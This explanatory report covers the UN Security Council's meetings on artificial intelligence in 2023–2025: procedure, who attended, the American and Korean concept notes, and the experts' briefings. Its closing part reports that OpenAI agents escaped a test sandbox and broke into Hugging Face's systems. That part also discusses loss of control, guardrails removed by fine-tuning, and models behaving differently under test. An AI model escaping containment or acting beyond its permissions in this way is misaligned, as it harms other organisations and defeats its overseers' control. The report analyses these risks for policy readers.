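# The UN Security Council's meetings on artificial intelligence in December 2024 and September 2025

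## How did artificial intelligence come before the Security Council, and who was in the room?

The United Nations Security Council held its first formal meeting on artificial intelligence (AI) on 18 July 2023. It met on the subject again on 19 December 2024, chaired by the American Secretary of State, and on 24 September 2025, chaired by the President of the Republic of Korea. Each time, the UN Secretary-General and two invited experts spoke first, and governments then described their hopes and fears about AI in war, peacekeeping and the world economy. The three meetings produced speeches but no resolution. Twenty-five states sat as Council members at one or more of the meetings, and fifteen of those sat at two or three, so their speeches can be compared to see who changed position as the technology advanced.

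### How the Council works

The UN Charter gives the Security Council primary responsibility for international peace and security. The Council has fifteen member states, each with one vote. Five of them, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, are permanent members, and each can veto a resolution. The General Assembly, in which every UN member has a seat, elects the other ten, who have no veto. It elects five each year for two-year terms.

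A resolution passes with nine votes in favour and no veto. It can bind every UN member state, and the Council uses resolutions to impose sanctions or authorise force. A presidential statement carries less weight. All fifteen members agree on the wording beforehand, and the President of the Council reads it out without a vote. Any member can hold up a statement, so negotiations can still be long. Members expected to adopt a statement on terrorism in September 2026, the first on that subject in five years. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) described reportedly tense talks beforehand over naming particular groups and over new language on technology.

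Holding a meeting is much easier than agreeing on a text, because the choice of what to discuss is a procedural matter that needs only nine votes and can't be vetoed. In practice, members mostly accept what the presidency proposes. The presidency passes to another member each month, in the English alphabetical order of the states' names. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs notes that the country held it twice in its 2024–2025 term, in June 2024 and September 2025. The member holding the presidency usually picks one or two "signature events", meetings on a theme it wants to be known for, and writes a concept note, a short paper giving the meeting's purpose and the questions it wants answered. The British note of 2023, a typical example, was attached to the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative* (2023), which the UN distributed as an official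 document on 17 July, the day before the meeting.

All three AI meetings were signature events held under an old and very broad agenda item, "Maintenance of international peace and security", so no presidency had to win agreement on a new item for AI. Using the existing item also means that nothing obliges the Council to return to the subject, which has so far come up when the state holding the presidency wanted it to. *Aware but Unwired*, a report from the Center on International Cooperation at New York University, argues that a separate agenda item or a standing body on AI would need more consensus among the permanent members than exists.

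Two of the Council's rules of procedure decide who else may speak. Rule 39 lets the Council invite officials and outside experts it considers competent to inform it, and the AI researchers were invited under this rule. Rule 37 lets it invite UN members that are not on the Council, which may speak but not vote. At a briefing, usually only the invited briefers and the fifteen Council members speak, while an open debate adds other states that have asked to speak. In both formats, the person in the chair runs the meeting, and what they say in that role is not evidence of their government's views. They give those views in a national statement, as the other members do, after announcing the change of role.

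### The three meetings

| Date | Chair | Briefers | Format | Official record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | James Cleverly, Foreign Secretary of the United Kingdom | António Guterres, UN Secretary-General; Jack Clark, co-founder of the AI company Anthropic; Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Briefing | S/PV.9381 |
| 19 December 2024 | Antony Blinken, US Secretary of State | António Guterres; Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta; Fei-Fei Li, Stanford University | Briefing | S/PV.9821 |
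| 24 September 2025, resumed twice | Lee Jae Myung, President of the Republic of Korea | António Guterres; Yoshua Bengio, Université de Montréal (by video); Yejin Choi, Stanford University | Open debate | S/PV.10005 and resumptions |

The July 2023 meeting is the baseline for the later ones. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a preview from an independent organisation that follows the Council, lists it among the signature events of the British presidency. According to the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), it opened at 10.05 a.m. under the title "Artificial intelligence: opportunities and risks for international peace and security", and Dame Barbara Woodward, the British ambassador, shared the chair with Cleverly. Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as one possible model, and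 asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026 against lethal autonomous weapons that function without human control. Clark told members that governments could not leave the development of AI to companies alone. He named misuse and unpredictability as two sources of danger, said that no standards yet existed for testing the most advanced systems, and argued that regulation had to begin with the ability to measure what a system can do. Yi Zeng distinguished military AI from AI for peace, and wanted the technology used to detect disinformation and defend networks, not to spread disinformation or attack networks.

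The December 2024 meeting followed the same format, with three briefers and then the members. In September 2025, the Korean presidency instead held an open debate during the General Assembly's high-level week, when heads of state and government are already in New York, which raised the rank of the speakers. The diplomat James Kariuki spoke for the United Kingdom in 2024, and the Deputy Prime Minister, David Lammy, spoke for it in 2025. Slovenia and Somalia sent their presidents, and Greece sent its prime minister. States outside the Council also took part, including Fiji, Kyrgyzstan, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal and Yemen. The first sitting lasted just over three hours. Two United Nations video listings show resumed sittings of three hours and seven minutes and of fifty minutes, which brings the total to about seven hours.

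### Related meetings, before and since

The Council had discussed related topics before it held a meeting on AI itself. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists formal meetings on technology and peacekeeping in August 2021 and on technology and security in May 2022. Another, on 21 October 2024, dealt with scientific developments and their effect on peace and security, and the Council adopted a presidential statement on science the same day. The Republic of Korea had chaired an open debate on threats in cyberspace with nearly 70 speakers during its earlier presidency in June 2024, according to a UN Security Council (2025) document on that month's work. Korea later used the same format for AI.

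Members also met informally, in Arria-formula meetings. These are named after the Venezuelan ambassador who started the practice in the 1990s. One or more members call them outside the official programme, and they adopt nothing. Albania and the United Arab Emirates called one in December 2023 on AI, hate speech and disinformation. Greece, France and the Republic of Korea called another on 4 April 2025 on "safe, inclusive, and trustworthy" AI. According to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), most participants in April welcomed further Council work on the theme, while one stressed state sovereignty and opposed the use of AI to interfere in other countries' affairs. All three hosts of the April meeting sat on the Council, and the meeting served partly as preparation for the open debate that one of them chaired five months later.

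Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts the Korean debate as the third formal meeting on AI. The next came on 23 September 2026, when France used its presidency to hold a briefing under its foreign minister. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) calls it the first Council meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Bengio returned as a briefer, alongside the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Including both OpenAI and Hugging Face was pointed, because in July 2026 AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, as Stanciuc reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). On 24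 November 2026 the Council met again, on conflict resolution in an age of AI and drones, and Global Issues covered the meeting live.

The United Kingdom, the United States, the Republic of Korea and France convened the four meetings devoted to AI. China and Russia convened none of them. The convening state picks the questions and the experts, so a member that dislikes the framing has to object in its speech.

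### Who sat at each meeting

The cover pages of the 2023 and 2024 records list the Council's members. For 2025, the UN's press summary, *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It'*, reports remarks from all fifteen members.

| States | July 2023 | December 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, France, Russia, United Kingdom, United States | member | member | member |
| Albania, Brazil, Gabon, Ghana, United Arab Emirates | member | – | – |
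| Ecuador, Japan, Malta, Mozambique, Switzerland | member | member | – |
| Algeria, Guyana, Republic of Korea, Sierra Leone, Slovenia | – | member | member |
| Denmark, Greece, Pakistan, Panama, Somalia | – | – | member |

The pattern in the table follows from the election rules. Elected members serve two-year terms, and the three meetings fell in three successive calendar years, so no elected state could attend all three as a member. The rules also allocate elected seats by region. Africa had three elected members each time, but they were Gabon, Ghana and Mozambique in 2023 and Algeria, Sierra Leone and Somalia in 2025.

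A new argument in the chamber may therefore have come from a new member, without any member changing its mind. In 2025, for example, Pakistan's defence minister told the Council that autonomous munitions had been used in that year's fighting with India, and cited this in warning about AI in a clash between nuclear-armed states. Pakistan had not sat on the Council in 2023 or 2024, and the fighting had not happened by then, so the speech is not evidence that anyone's view had shifted. The president of Somalia, also a new member, warned of "digital colonialism". The speeches of Algeria and Sierra Leone, which sat at both of the later meetings, are better evidence of whether African members had hardened their position on access to AI.

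Change is therefore best measured among the fifteen states that spoke as members at least twice, though they cover different periods. Ecuador, Japan, Malta, Mozambique and Switzerland spoke as members in 2023 and 2024, and Algeria, Guyana, the Republic of Korea, Sierra Leone and Slovenia did so in 2024 and 2025. Only the five permanent members did so in all three years, and they are probably a poor guide to the rest because they have the most at stake in military AI. The open debate helps a little, since a state that had left the Council could ask to speak again under rule 37.

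Some states changed governments between the meetings at which they spoke. Joe Biden's administration spoke for the United States in 2023 and 2024, and Donald Trump's in 2025. In the United Kingdom, a Labour government replaced a Conservative one in July 2024. The Republic of Korea elected Lee in June 2025, half a year after its ambassador spoke at Blinken's meeting. If one of these states changed its position, the change of government is the first explanation to consider, before any developments in AI.

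### What the records can bear

The UN publishes a verbatim record of every formal public meeting of the Council, under the symbol S/PV and a number. These records are the best source, but they first appear as provisional texts, which delegations may correct. The English record prints English speeches as delivered and translates all others. The wording of a Russian, Chinese or French speech is therefore the translator's, and a single changed word between two meetings is weak evidence of a new position. Translation is less likely to distort repeated arguments and concrete proposals.

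Two quicker sources exist alongside the official record for September 2025. One is the press summary, which is labelled "Not an official record" and gives most speakers a sentence or two, grouped by theme. It is reliable enough to establish that a state raised a point, but not that a state left one out, because it omits most of what each delegation said.

The other is the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an online transcript that speech-recognition software produced from the recording. It covers the whole first sitting and is useful for following an argument, but it garbles names and other words. Bengio appears as "Joshua Vencio" when the chair introduces him and as "Benjio" when the chair thanks him, and Choi becomes "Chai" a little later. Where Bengio spoke of losing control, the transcript has "the loss of human control to advance the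 AI", which makes sense only if the last words were something like "of advanced AI". The error turns a warning about machines out of control into a remark about speeding up their development. The UN states that these transcripts are not official records, so S/PV.10005 and its resumptions are the better source for a speaker's exact words.

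## What did the American and Korean presidencies ask the Council to discuss?

In December 2024 the American presidency asked how governments in general should develop and govern AI, whereas in September 2025 the Korean presidency asked mostly what the Security Council could do about it. Antony Blinken chaired the American meeting, which lasted one morning and had 18 speakers, while the debate that President Lee Jae Myung opened ran over three days and had 83.

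### The two concept notes

The American note seems never to have become an official UN document. Security Council Report's catalogue entry, *Concept Note* (2024), lists it under "Other" with no UN symbol, and the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024), shows that Blinken cited no document when he opened the meeting. The United States probably just sent the note to the other members. The Korean ambassador, Cha, asked the Secretary-General to circulate Korea's note in *Letter dated 19 September 2025 from the Permanent Representative* (2025), and the UN issued it as S/2025/593 on 22 September, two days before the debate. Britain had done the same in 2023, when its note became S/2023/528.

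Before the December meeting, Security Council Report published four of the American questions. There may have been others, because Sierra Leone's ambassador said he was answering "key questions" on how AI could help to maintain peace, and none of the four is quite on that subject. Korea also asked four questions. The table shortens both sets and keeps their original order, so questions in the same row don't always cover the same subject.

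| | United States, December 2024 | Republic of Korea, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How can the international community ensure that people develop and use AI responsibly? | How can states use AI to advance peace and security, and how should they guide its development to that end? |
| 2 | How can the international community govern AI so that it contributes to peace while digital divides narrow? | How can the Council help ensure responsible use, for example in line with international law and in support of peace processes, conflict prevention, peace operations and early warning? |
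| 3 | What more can states do to identify and reduce risks without a "patchwork" of rules that hampers innovation and denies developing countries the benefits? | What are the most urgent risks of misuse, and how can the Council help address them "through its tools and mandates"? |
| 4 | What more can states do to ensure safeguards for military AI? | How can the Council reinforce the work on responsible AI already under way at the UN and elsewhere? |

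The American questions are about what "the international community" and member states can do, and none mentions the Council. A government could have answered them just as well in the General Assembly or at a summit. Three of the four Korean questions are about the Council, so a government answering them fully had to name something for the Council to do or explain why it should do nothing. Korea did not define "tools and mandates", but the phrase presumably covers resolutions, sanctions and the mandates of peacekeeping missions. Blinken went further than the American questions when he told members that they should help set and eventually enforce norms on AI.

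The United States also treated regulation as potentially harmful. Its "patchwork" question presumably reflects a concern that companies facing many incompatible sets of rules will build less and stay out of small or poor markets. Korea did not ask about harm from regulation or about digital divides.

The contrast is less simple on military AI. The United States devoted a question to it, while none of Korea's four questions mentions armed forces. But elsewhere in the note, Cha gave the spread of AI-enabled weapon platforms and decision-support systems (software that proposes targets or actions to a commander) as a reason for holding the debate then. One of the three stated objectives was for governments to share how they develop, deploy and use AI, including in the military. That is more demanding than a question about safeguards, because a state can favour safeguards without revealing anything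 about its own forces.

Korea also argued in its note for the Council's involvement, saying that the Council could draw attention to risks outside the remit of other UN bodies and study how misuse or "unintended consequences" of AI might affect a crisis or a peace operation. Neither presidency's questions mention loss of control, and "unintended consequences" is the closest reference to it in Korea's note.

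### Russia's attack on the American note

Only Russia criticised the American note in the chamber. Its ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, said he had found it "quite entertaining" to read. He accused the United States of looking for a way to govern AI internationally while keeping some industries or states outside the rules.

Most of his evidence came from other fields. He said the United States had helped found the world trade system, then blocked the World Trade Organization and turned to illegitimate sanctions when its dominance began to fade. He also accused it of championing climate policy while extracting and exporting more oil and gas, and of praising the inviolability of property before joining London and Brussels in plundering other countries' reserves.

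Nebenzia's only AI example was that the US Bureau of Industry and Security had blacklisted four Russian technology companies on 11 December, eight days before the meeting. One of them, NtechLab, makes facial-recognition software and had beaten a Google team in a competition run by the University of Washington. Nebenzia contrasted the blacklisting with the promise of a "non-discriminatory business environment" in the General Assembly resolution on AI that the United States had sponsored that March. He did not mention the US reasons for the blacklisting.

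None of the four published questions proposes an exemption for any industry or country, so the accusation is wrong about the note's content, though it is more persuasive as a comment on motive. The United States is home to most of the largest AI companies, as Blinken reminded the Council. Those companies benefit from light, uniform rules, so a question about rules that hamper innovation suits them. But the same question also covered developing countries' access to AI, and Nebenzia went on to call growing technological inequality one of the main threats in the field. He and the American drafters agreed that this was a problem but disagreed about who was causing it.

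China's ambassador, Fu Cong, made a related complaint about "small cliques" and "small enclaves with high walls", but did not criticize the concept note. Nobody replied to Nebenzia. He also argued more broadly that the Council was the wrong place to discuss AI, an objection that would have applied to any concept note.

### One morning and three days

Blinken opened the meeting at 9.35 a.m., and it ended at 11.50. The foreign ministers of Ecuador and Mozambique attended in person, and ambassadors and other diplomats spoke for the twelve other members besides the United States. The eighteen speakers had an average of about seven and a half minutes each.

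Korea planned for a much longer list of speakers. In its note, it asked them to keep to three minutes and encouraged groups of states to make joint statements. The debate began at 3 p.m. on 24 September and resumed on the afternoon of 25 September. The final sitting was almost certainly on 26 September. The United Nations video listing dates it 25 September, but the data behind the Spanish-language listing, the United Nations' *La inteligencia artificial y la paz y la seguridad internacionales* (2025), schedule it for 26 September at 14.00 UTC, which is 10 a.m. in New York. Türkiye's deputy foreign minister, who spoke first at that sitting, said the debate was on its third day, according to the United Nations transcript.

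The figure of 83 speakers, which includes international organisations as well as states, comes from *Republic of Korea Demonstrates Leadership in International Peace and Security* (2025), by South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Over about seven hours, that averages roughly five minutes each, including the chair's introductions, so many speakers must have exceeded the limit. Ten states and Interpol, the international police organisation, spoke at the last sitting before Pakistan took the floor again to rebut another delegation's accusations.

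According to the ministry, Lee was the first Korean president to chair a Council meeting. The debate was conspicuous for the rank and number of its speakers. Korea asked what the Council could do with its tools, but had decided in advance that the debate would produce no text. Sangjin Kim, speaking for the presidency at the start of the month, told reporters that the purpose was an open exchange of views, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Security Council President on Programme of Work for September*. When a reporter asked whether he would consider running a meeting with AI to find a solution to the deadlock over Ukraine and Gaza, Kim said he would not.

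### Why Korea took up the subject

Kim presented the debate as part of a longer Korean effort. Korea had introduced a resolution on digital technology and human rights at the UN Human Rights Council every two years since 2019. In 2023 it and the Netherlands co-hosted the first summit on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM). In May 2024 it hosted the AI Seoul Summit, which adopted a declaration on safety, innovation and inclusivity. That September it hosted the second REAIM summit in Seoul with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom. The summit ended with a "Blueprint for Action" that set out principles for military AI.

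Korea then took the subject to the General Assembly, drafting a resolution on military AI with the Netherlands. The Assembly adopted it as resolution 79/239 on 24 December 2024, five days after Blinken's meeting. According to UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, the Secretary-General then invited governments, companies and others to submit their views, with a focus on military uses other than lethal autonomous weapons. A separate group of experts in Geneva already deals with those weapons. That division of labour may explain why Korea's concept note covered decision-support systems as well as weapon platforms.

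At Blinken's meeting, the Korean ambassador, Joonkook Hwang, promised new training and support for other countries in 2025. That year Korea paid for a series of dialogues on military AI run by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. The series included two public webinars, one on building countries' capacity (UNODA, 2025). Korea therefore had its own programme to promote in September 2025, when it asked how the Council could reinforce existing initiatives, several of which were Korean.

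Korea also has more direct interests. In December 2024 Hwang warned the Council about North Korea, which steals cryptocurrency to pay for weapons of mass destruction. But Kim told reporters in September 2025 that the debate would not focus on North Korea's use of AI, or on American restrictions on exports of Korean chips to China. Either subject would have divided the permanent members. Leaving them out kept the discussion general and suited a government that wanted to be seen as a convener. Lee was also thinking of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), which Korea was chairing that year. He planned to present his ideas on AI at its meetings in Gyeongju at the end of October, according to KOCIS, the Korean government's information service.

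### Lee's statement

Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Presides Over Security Council Open Debate* reports that, shortly before the debate, Lee compared the changes brought by AI to the appearance of the nuclear threat eighty years earlier and called for new forms of governance to match. His national statement, which followed the three briefings, was less sombre. He cited Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work underlies much of modern AI, who has compared today's systems to a tiger cub. Lee said the cub might grow into a predator that devours people or into a companion like the tiger in the animated film *KPop Demon Hunters*. Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Jaemyung's Opening Remarks at the UN Security Council Open Debate* has the same passage in a different translation. Lee also compared AI to a knife in the hands of a chef or a robber.

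The knife image implies that AI does harm only when someone misuses it, while the tiger image implies that AI can act by itself. Lee seemed to have both dangers in mind, since he said AI might soon be able to judge and decide like a human being, and later warned of what would follow if it escaped human control.

Lee then said that AI, used well, could help with low growth and high prices, and with problems in health, food and education. He warned that unprepared countries might find themselves behind a "silicon curtain", a technological divide worse than the Iron Curtain of the Cold War. Lee did not blame anyone for this divide. The foreign minister of Belarus used nearly the same phrase the next day, according to the United Nations transcript, but he accused the West of drawing the curtain on purpose to keep other countries out.

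Lee's central argument was that the only workable course was to compete for national interest while cooperating for the benefit of humankind. He said AI was becoming a key element of national power, so it was impossible to reverse technological progress "like the Luddites", the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. If AI did bring humanity down, he said, it would probably be because governments had failed to agree on common global norms.

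He said AI could make military intelligence, surveillance, logistics and planning more precise. It could also help to monitor the spread of weapons of mass destruction and deliver aid faster. He named disinformation, terrorism, cyberattacks and an AI-driven arms race as dangers. He did not explain how to tell that arms race from the competition he had just accepted. This is the weakest point in the speech, because governments in an arms race also believe they are pursuing their national interest.

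Lee then reviewed Korea's record, from the Seoul summits to the General Assembly resolution, and announced that Korea was seeking adoption of an "APEC AI Initiative" to spread the economic benefits of AI. He said Korea wanted "AI for all" to become normal at home and abroad. He asked the Council only in general terms to reassess the security landscape and look for new collective responses. He named no tool or mandate, leaving others to answer the question Korea had posed.

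### How far the notes shaped the speeches

Delegations usually prepare their speeches in advance from positions their governments already hold, so a speech that resembles a concept note is weak evidence of influence. Some speeches in December 2024 did closely match the American note. Malta's ambassador discussed responsible development, governance and digital divides, an "international AI ecosystem" and military safeguards, in the same order as the American questions. The British speaker, James Kariuki, linked peace and security to narrowing digital divides in almost the American wording. France warned against fragmented rules, and Japan and Switzerland wanted different systems of governance to work together.

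Most of these themes also appear in the Global Digital Compact and the General Assembly's resolutions on AI, all adopted that year, and members would probably have raised them without prompting. Members also went beyond what the United States had asked about. Switzerland built its speech around three tasks for the Council, and France suggested using AI to monitor sanctions.

The Korean note's influence is easier to see. Apart from Korea, four elected members spoke at both meetings, and three of them had more specific ideas about the Council's role the second time. In 2024 Guyana urged the Council to consider how it could advance various recommendations. In 2025 it proposed using AI to detect sanctions evasion and track ceasefire violations, according to the United Nations transcript. Slovenia wanted AI discussed in briefings and under existing mandates in 2024, and requested regular reports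 from the Secretary-General in 2025. Sierra Leone mostly listed ways AI could help peacemakers at the first meeting, but at the second it described what the Council could do to promote safeguards and good practice. Its foreign minister also repeated much of the note's title and its phrase about regions of "acute vulnerability", so his delegation had evidently worked from the text. The fourth member was Algeria, whose foreign minister proposed nothing for the Council in 2025.

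More senior speakers and another nine months of diplomacy may explain part of the change. But states outside the Council responded in the same way. El Salvador listed the risks it saw as most critical and invited the Council to consider how to address them within its mandates, almost a direct reply to Korea's third question. Singapore named three roles for the Council. Brazil rejected the premise and said the General Assembly remained the right forum for making policy on AI.

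Korea had less success with its invitation to share military practice. Singapore and Canada listed the principles that their armed forces follow, such as reliability and accountability, without describing any system in use. Ukraine's foreign minister gave more detail, saying that his country used AI in air defence and against Russian electronic warfare, and had begun testing it for clearing mines. In the final sitting, Malaysia accused Israel of using AI to target civilians in Gaza. Israel's representative did not say how its forces choose targets. He defended military AI in general terms, named the international declarations his country supports and regretted that some delegations had politicised the debate.

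Korea's questions did not include unequal access to AI, but Somalia, Algeria and Nepal all spent a large part of their time on it. So did Lee, who spoke of a "silicon curtain".

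## What did the four AI researchers tell the Council, and how have their claims held up?

Yann LeCun made the boldest predictions of the four, and they have held up worst. In December 2024 he told the Council that AI systems could not really reason and that open models would inevitably dominate. AI has since helped prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics, and Meta, his employer at the time, keeps its strongest model closed. Yoshua Bengio's main warning in September 2025, that nobody knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, still holds. Fei-Fei Li and Yejin Choi mostly made recommendations, which are harder to test. Both worried that a handful of companies in a few countries build the most advanced AI, and they still do.

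### LeCun's case for open models

LeCun spoke as chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University. According to the Council's record, he began from the idea that AI amplifies human intelligence. He said that within a decade everyone would have a staff of AI assistants, reached through smartphones and smart glasses, and that AI systems would eventually hold all human knowledge.

LeCun based most of his argument on that forecast. If people get nearly all their information through AI, whoever controls the assistants controls what people read, and he said many governments would not accept a handful of companies holding that power. He therefore wanted many assistants, reflecting many cultures. To build an assistant, developers train a foundation model, a large general-purpose system, and then fine-tune it, or train it further for a particular use. LeCun wanted the foundation model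 to be a common resource, free for anyone to adapt, with data centres around the world training it jointly on cultural material in every language.

He said such models would inevitably dominate because infrastructure software always ends up open-source. He gave the internet and mobile networks as examples, describing their software as entirely open-source. This is wrong for mobile networks. Their technical standards are public, but much of the equipment runs on proprietary software from companies such as Ericsson, Huawei and Nokia. Meta's own Llama models were better evidence. Users had downloaded them 650 million times since mid-2023, and developers had published 85,000 models derived from them.

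On safety, LeCun said that developers must test foundation models rigorously, but he saw no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk, or even a much greater threat than search engines and textbooks. A United Nations press summary, *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*, links this remark to disinformation. In the verbatim record, LeCun discussed disinformation separately and called predictions of a flood of it overblown. He thought current systems were too limited to be very dangerous because they did not understand the physical world, had no persistent memory, "cannot really reason or plan" and learned new skills more slowly than people or even animals.

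LeCun did expect AI to surpass human intellect eventually, though not tomorrow. He almost certainly meant that superintelligent systems would probably arrive over the next decade or two and would then do our bidding, because guardrails would shape their behaviour. The record puts a full stop before "probably over the next decade or two", so the phrase seems to describe how long the systems will obey us rather than when they will arrive.

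LeCun asked governments for joint training of a free universal model and for uniform rules that would not hinder open models. Both requests suited Meta, which gave its models away and also sold smart glasses. The request for uniform rules also fitted the American presidency's question about a "patchwork" of regulation. He connected his case only weakly to the Council's work, saying that AI would serve peace by spreading knowledge and driving growth, much as the printing press had spread knowledge. Printing also spread the propaganda of Europe's religious wars, so the comparison doesn't show that spreading knowledge makes states more peaceful.

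### Bengio's warning

Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton. By 2025 he was co-president and scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit he had recently launched to develop safer AI. He also chaired the International AI Safety Report, in which more than 100 independent experts assess the evidence on advanced AI under a mandate from 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN. The report's secretariat is in Britain, according to the UK government (2025).

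Bengio said that AI had improved faster than experts, including him, had expected, according to the United Nations transcript. If the trends continued, some systems could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks in as little as five years, or perhaps ten. Companies were starting to use AI in AI research, which might speed up progress further, though he said nobody could know how fast it would be. He also said scientists did not know how to design AI that would not harm people and would always follow instructions.

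One of his examples was weak. He told members that OpenAI had just found hallucinations, false statements that an AI system presents as fact, to be unavoidable with known designs. OpenAI was less categorical in its paper. It argued that a model could avoid hallucinating by declining to answer when unsure, and it partly blamed tests that reward guessing.

Bengio then described three risks from the International AI Safety Report. The first was concentrated power, since AI as capable as people could give a few companies or countries an economic or military advantage over everyone else. The second was malicious use, such as using AI to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The third was misalignment, the failure of an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, which in the extreme case could put AI irreversibly outside anyone's control. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must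 Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* reverses the order, which makes loss of control look like his leading concern.

Bengio asked governments to plan for loss of control even if its probability was small. LeCun had told the Council that there was no evidence of existential risk from current AI. Both can be right, because Bengio was talking about what future systems might do. The two men differ over how much evidence governments need before they act.

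Bengio wanted more safety research, better ways to verify international agreements, more transparency from companies and internationally agreed limits on AI. He too had an interest, though not a commercial one. He described LawZero's work to the Council and said the world needed many more such projects.

### Are guardrails a solved kind of problem?

LeCun and Bengio addressed the Council nine months apart, and neither mentioned the other. Their forecasts overlap more than their reputations suggest. Bengio's forecast of five to ten years means 2030 to 2035, and LeCun's of one to two decades means 2034 to 2044, though LeCun was forecasting more capable AI. They disagree mainly about whether people will be able to control such systems.

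LeCun compared guardrails to inviolable laws that would shape human behaviour. People can break ordinary laws, so he must have had something stronger in mind. He did not tell the Council how such guardrails would work, but the design he favours suggests one way. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he has since promoted "world models", systems that learn how the physical world behaves and predict the results of their own actions. Such a system could reject any plan whose predicted outcome broke a fixed limit.

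For such guardrails to work, someone would have to express a limit such as "do not harm people" in a form that a machine could apply to situations that person never imagined. The system's predictions would also have to be accurate, because the guardrails would miss any harm it failed to foresee. LeCun treats both as engineering problems. According to Bengio, nobody can yet do either reliably, and companies may build very powerful systems before anyone can. He still sees a use for guardrails, and LawZero's project, which he calls "Scientist AI", is meant to act as one by checking whether other AI systems meet safety specifications.

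LeCun's assurance covered future systems with a new design, whereas Bengio said that nobody could reliably control even the most advanced AI that already existed. Misbehaviour by today's models therefore directly supports Bengio's claim, though LeCun can reply that his assurance didn't cover those models.

LeCun has had to respond to one serious case, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he called such incidents "totally preventable". He thought the agents did exactly what people had asked, and he blamed badly designed sandboxes, the isolated environments in which developers run untested software. He has some support from the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who also held OpenAI's management responsible, and from a safety researcher at OpenAI, who has named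 the laboratories' poor grasp of cybersecurity as a major source of danger.

LeCun is probably right that a better sandbox would have stopped the agents. But a sandbox is a guardrail, and one of the world's leading AI companies built one that failed to contain them. If control depends on competent builders, it's odd to promise it on behalf of everyone who will ever build AI. It also isn't reassuring that the agents did what people asked, because pursuing instructions by means nobody wanted is a textbook case of misalignment. Comparing chatbots with search engines and textbooks was reasonable in 2024, but the comparison no longer works for agents that can break into another company's systems.

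LeCun's belief in guardrails also conflicts with his belief in open models. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can train it to ignore its safety training, so a guardrail inside a freely available model can't be inviolable. In October 2026 Meta released a model called Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) explains that the company gave the model extra safety training because open release carries its own risks. The accompanying documentation recommends but doesn't require that developers add further guardrails.

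Meta judged that the model met the thresholds in its own safety framework, and released it while promising a full evaluation report "soon". Nobody can recall a model once other people have copies, so outsiders could examine the full evidence only after the release had become irreversible. This is a fair example of the important decisions behind closed doors that Bengio had complained about to the Council. Good behaviour in a test is also weaker evidence than it used to be, because models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, as the second edition of the International AI Safety Report warned in February 2026.

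Bengio's claim that nobody can make advanced AI reliably safe therefore still holds. Nobody can yet judge LeCun's assurance about superintelligent systems, because the systems he described do not exist.

### Can AI reason?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Anthropic's model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs and confirmed it the next day. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another famous problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

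Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work over several months and argues that current AI could not have managed alone. This is a good objection to the view that AI no longer needs mathematicians. But it does little to support LeCun's claim, because a system that couldn't reason would not have been much use to Alpöge at any stage.

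The other objection is that people can hardly read the proof. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first gave its length as more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and the true figure was about 60,000. Mathematicians may learn little from the proof for some time, which limits its value to them, but every step is still valid.

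LeCun has since narrowed his position. In Seoul in October 2026, he granted that language models excel at programming and mathematics, where they work with predictable sequences. He now focused his criticism on the physical world, which is much harder to predict. He pointed out, IT之家 reports, that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours, while no company has built a car that can drive itself anywhere without human help. At the end of November, ten days after the Riemann proof, he was still arguing that training on text alone would never produce human-level intelligence, according to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). His points to the Council about physical understanding and speed of learning may well stand, but his unqualified claim that AI could not really reason is no longer true.

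LeCun told Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in November 2025 that he was leaving, and then raised a reported $1 billion for AMI, a company that builds world models, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). AMI's prospects depend largely on language models falling short, so LeCun now has a financial stake in saying that they will. But two of the other three briefers also looked beyond text. Choi told the Council that children gain common sense by observing the world and not by reading endless words, and Li described her work on "spatial intelligence", the ability of AI to perceive and act in three dimensions.

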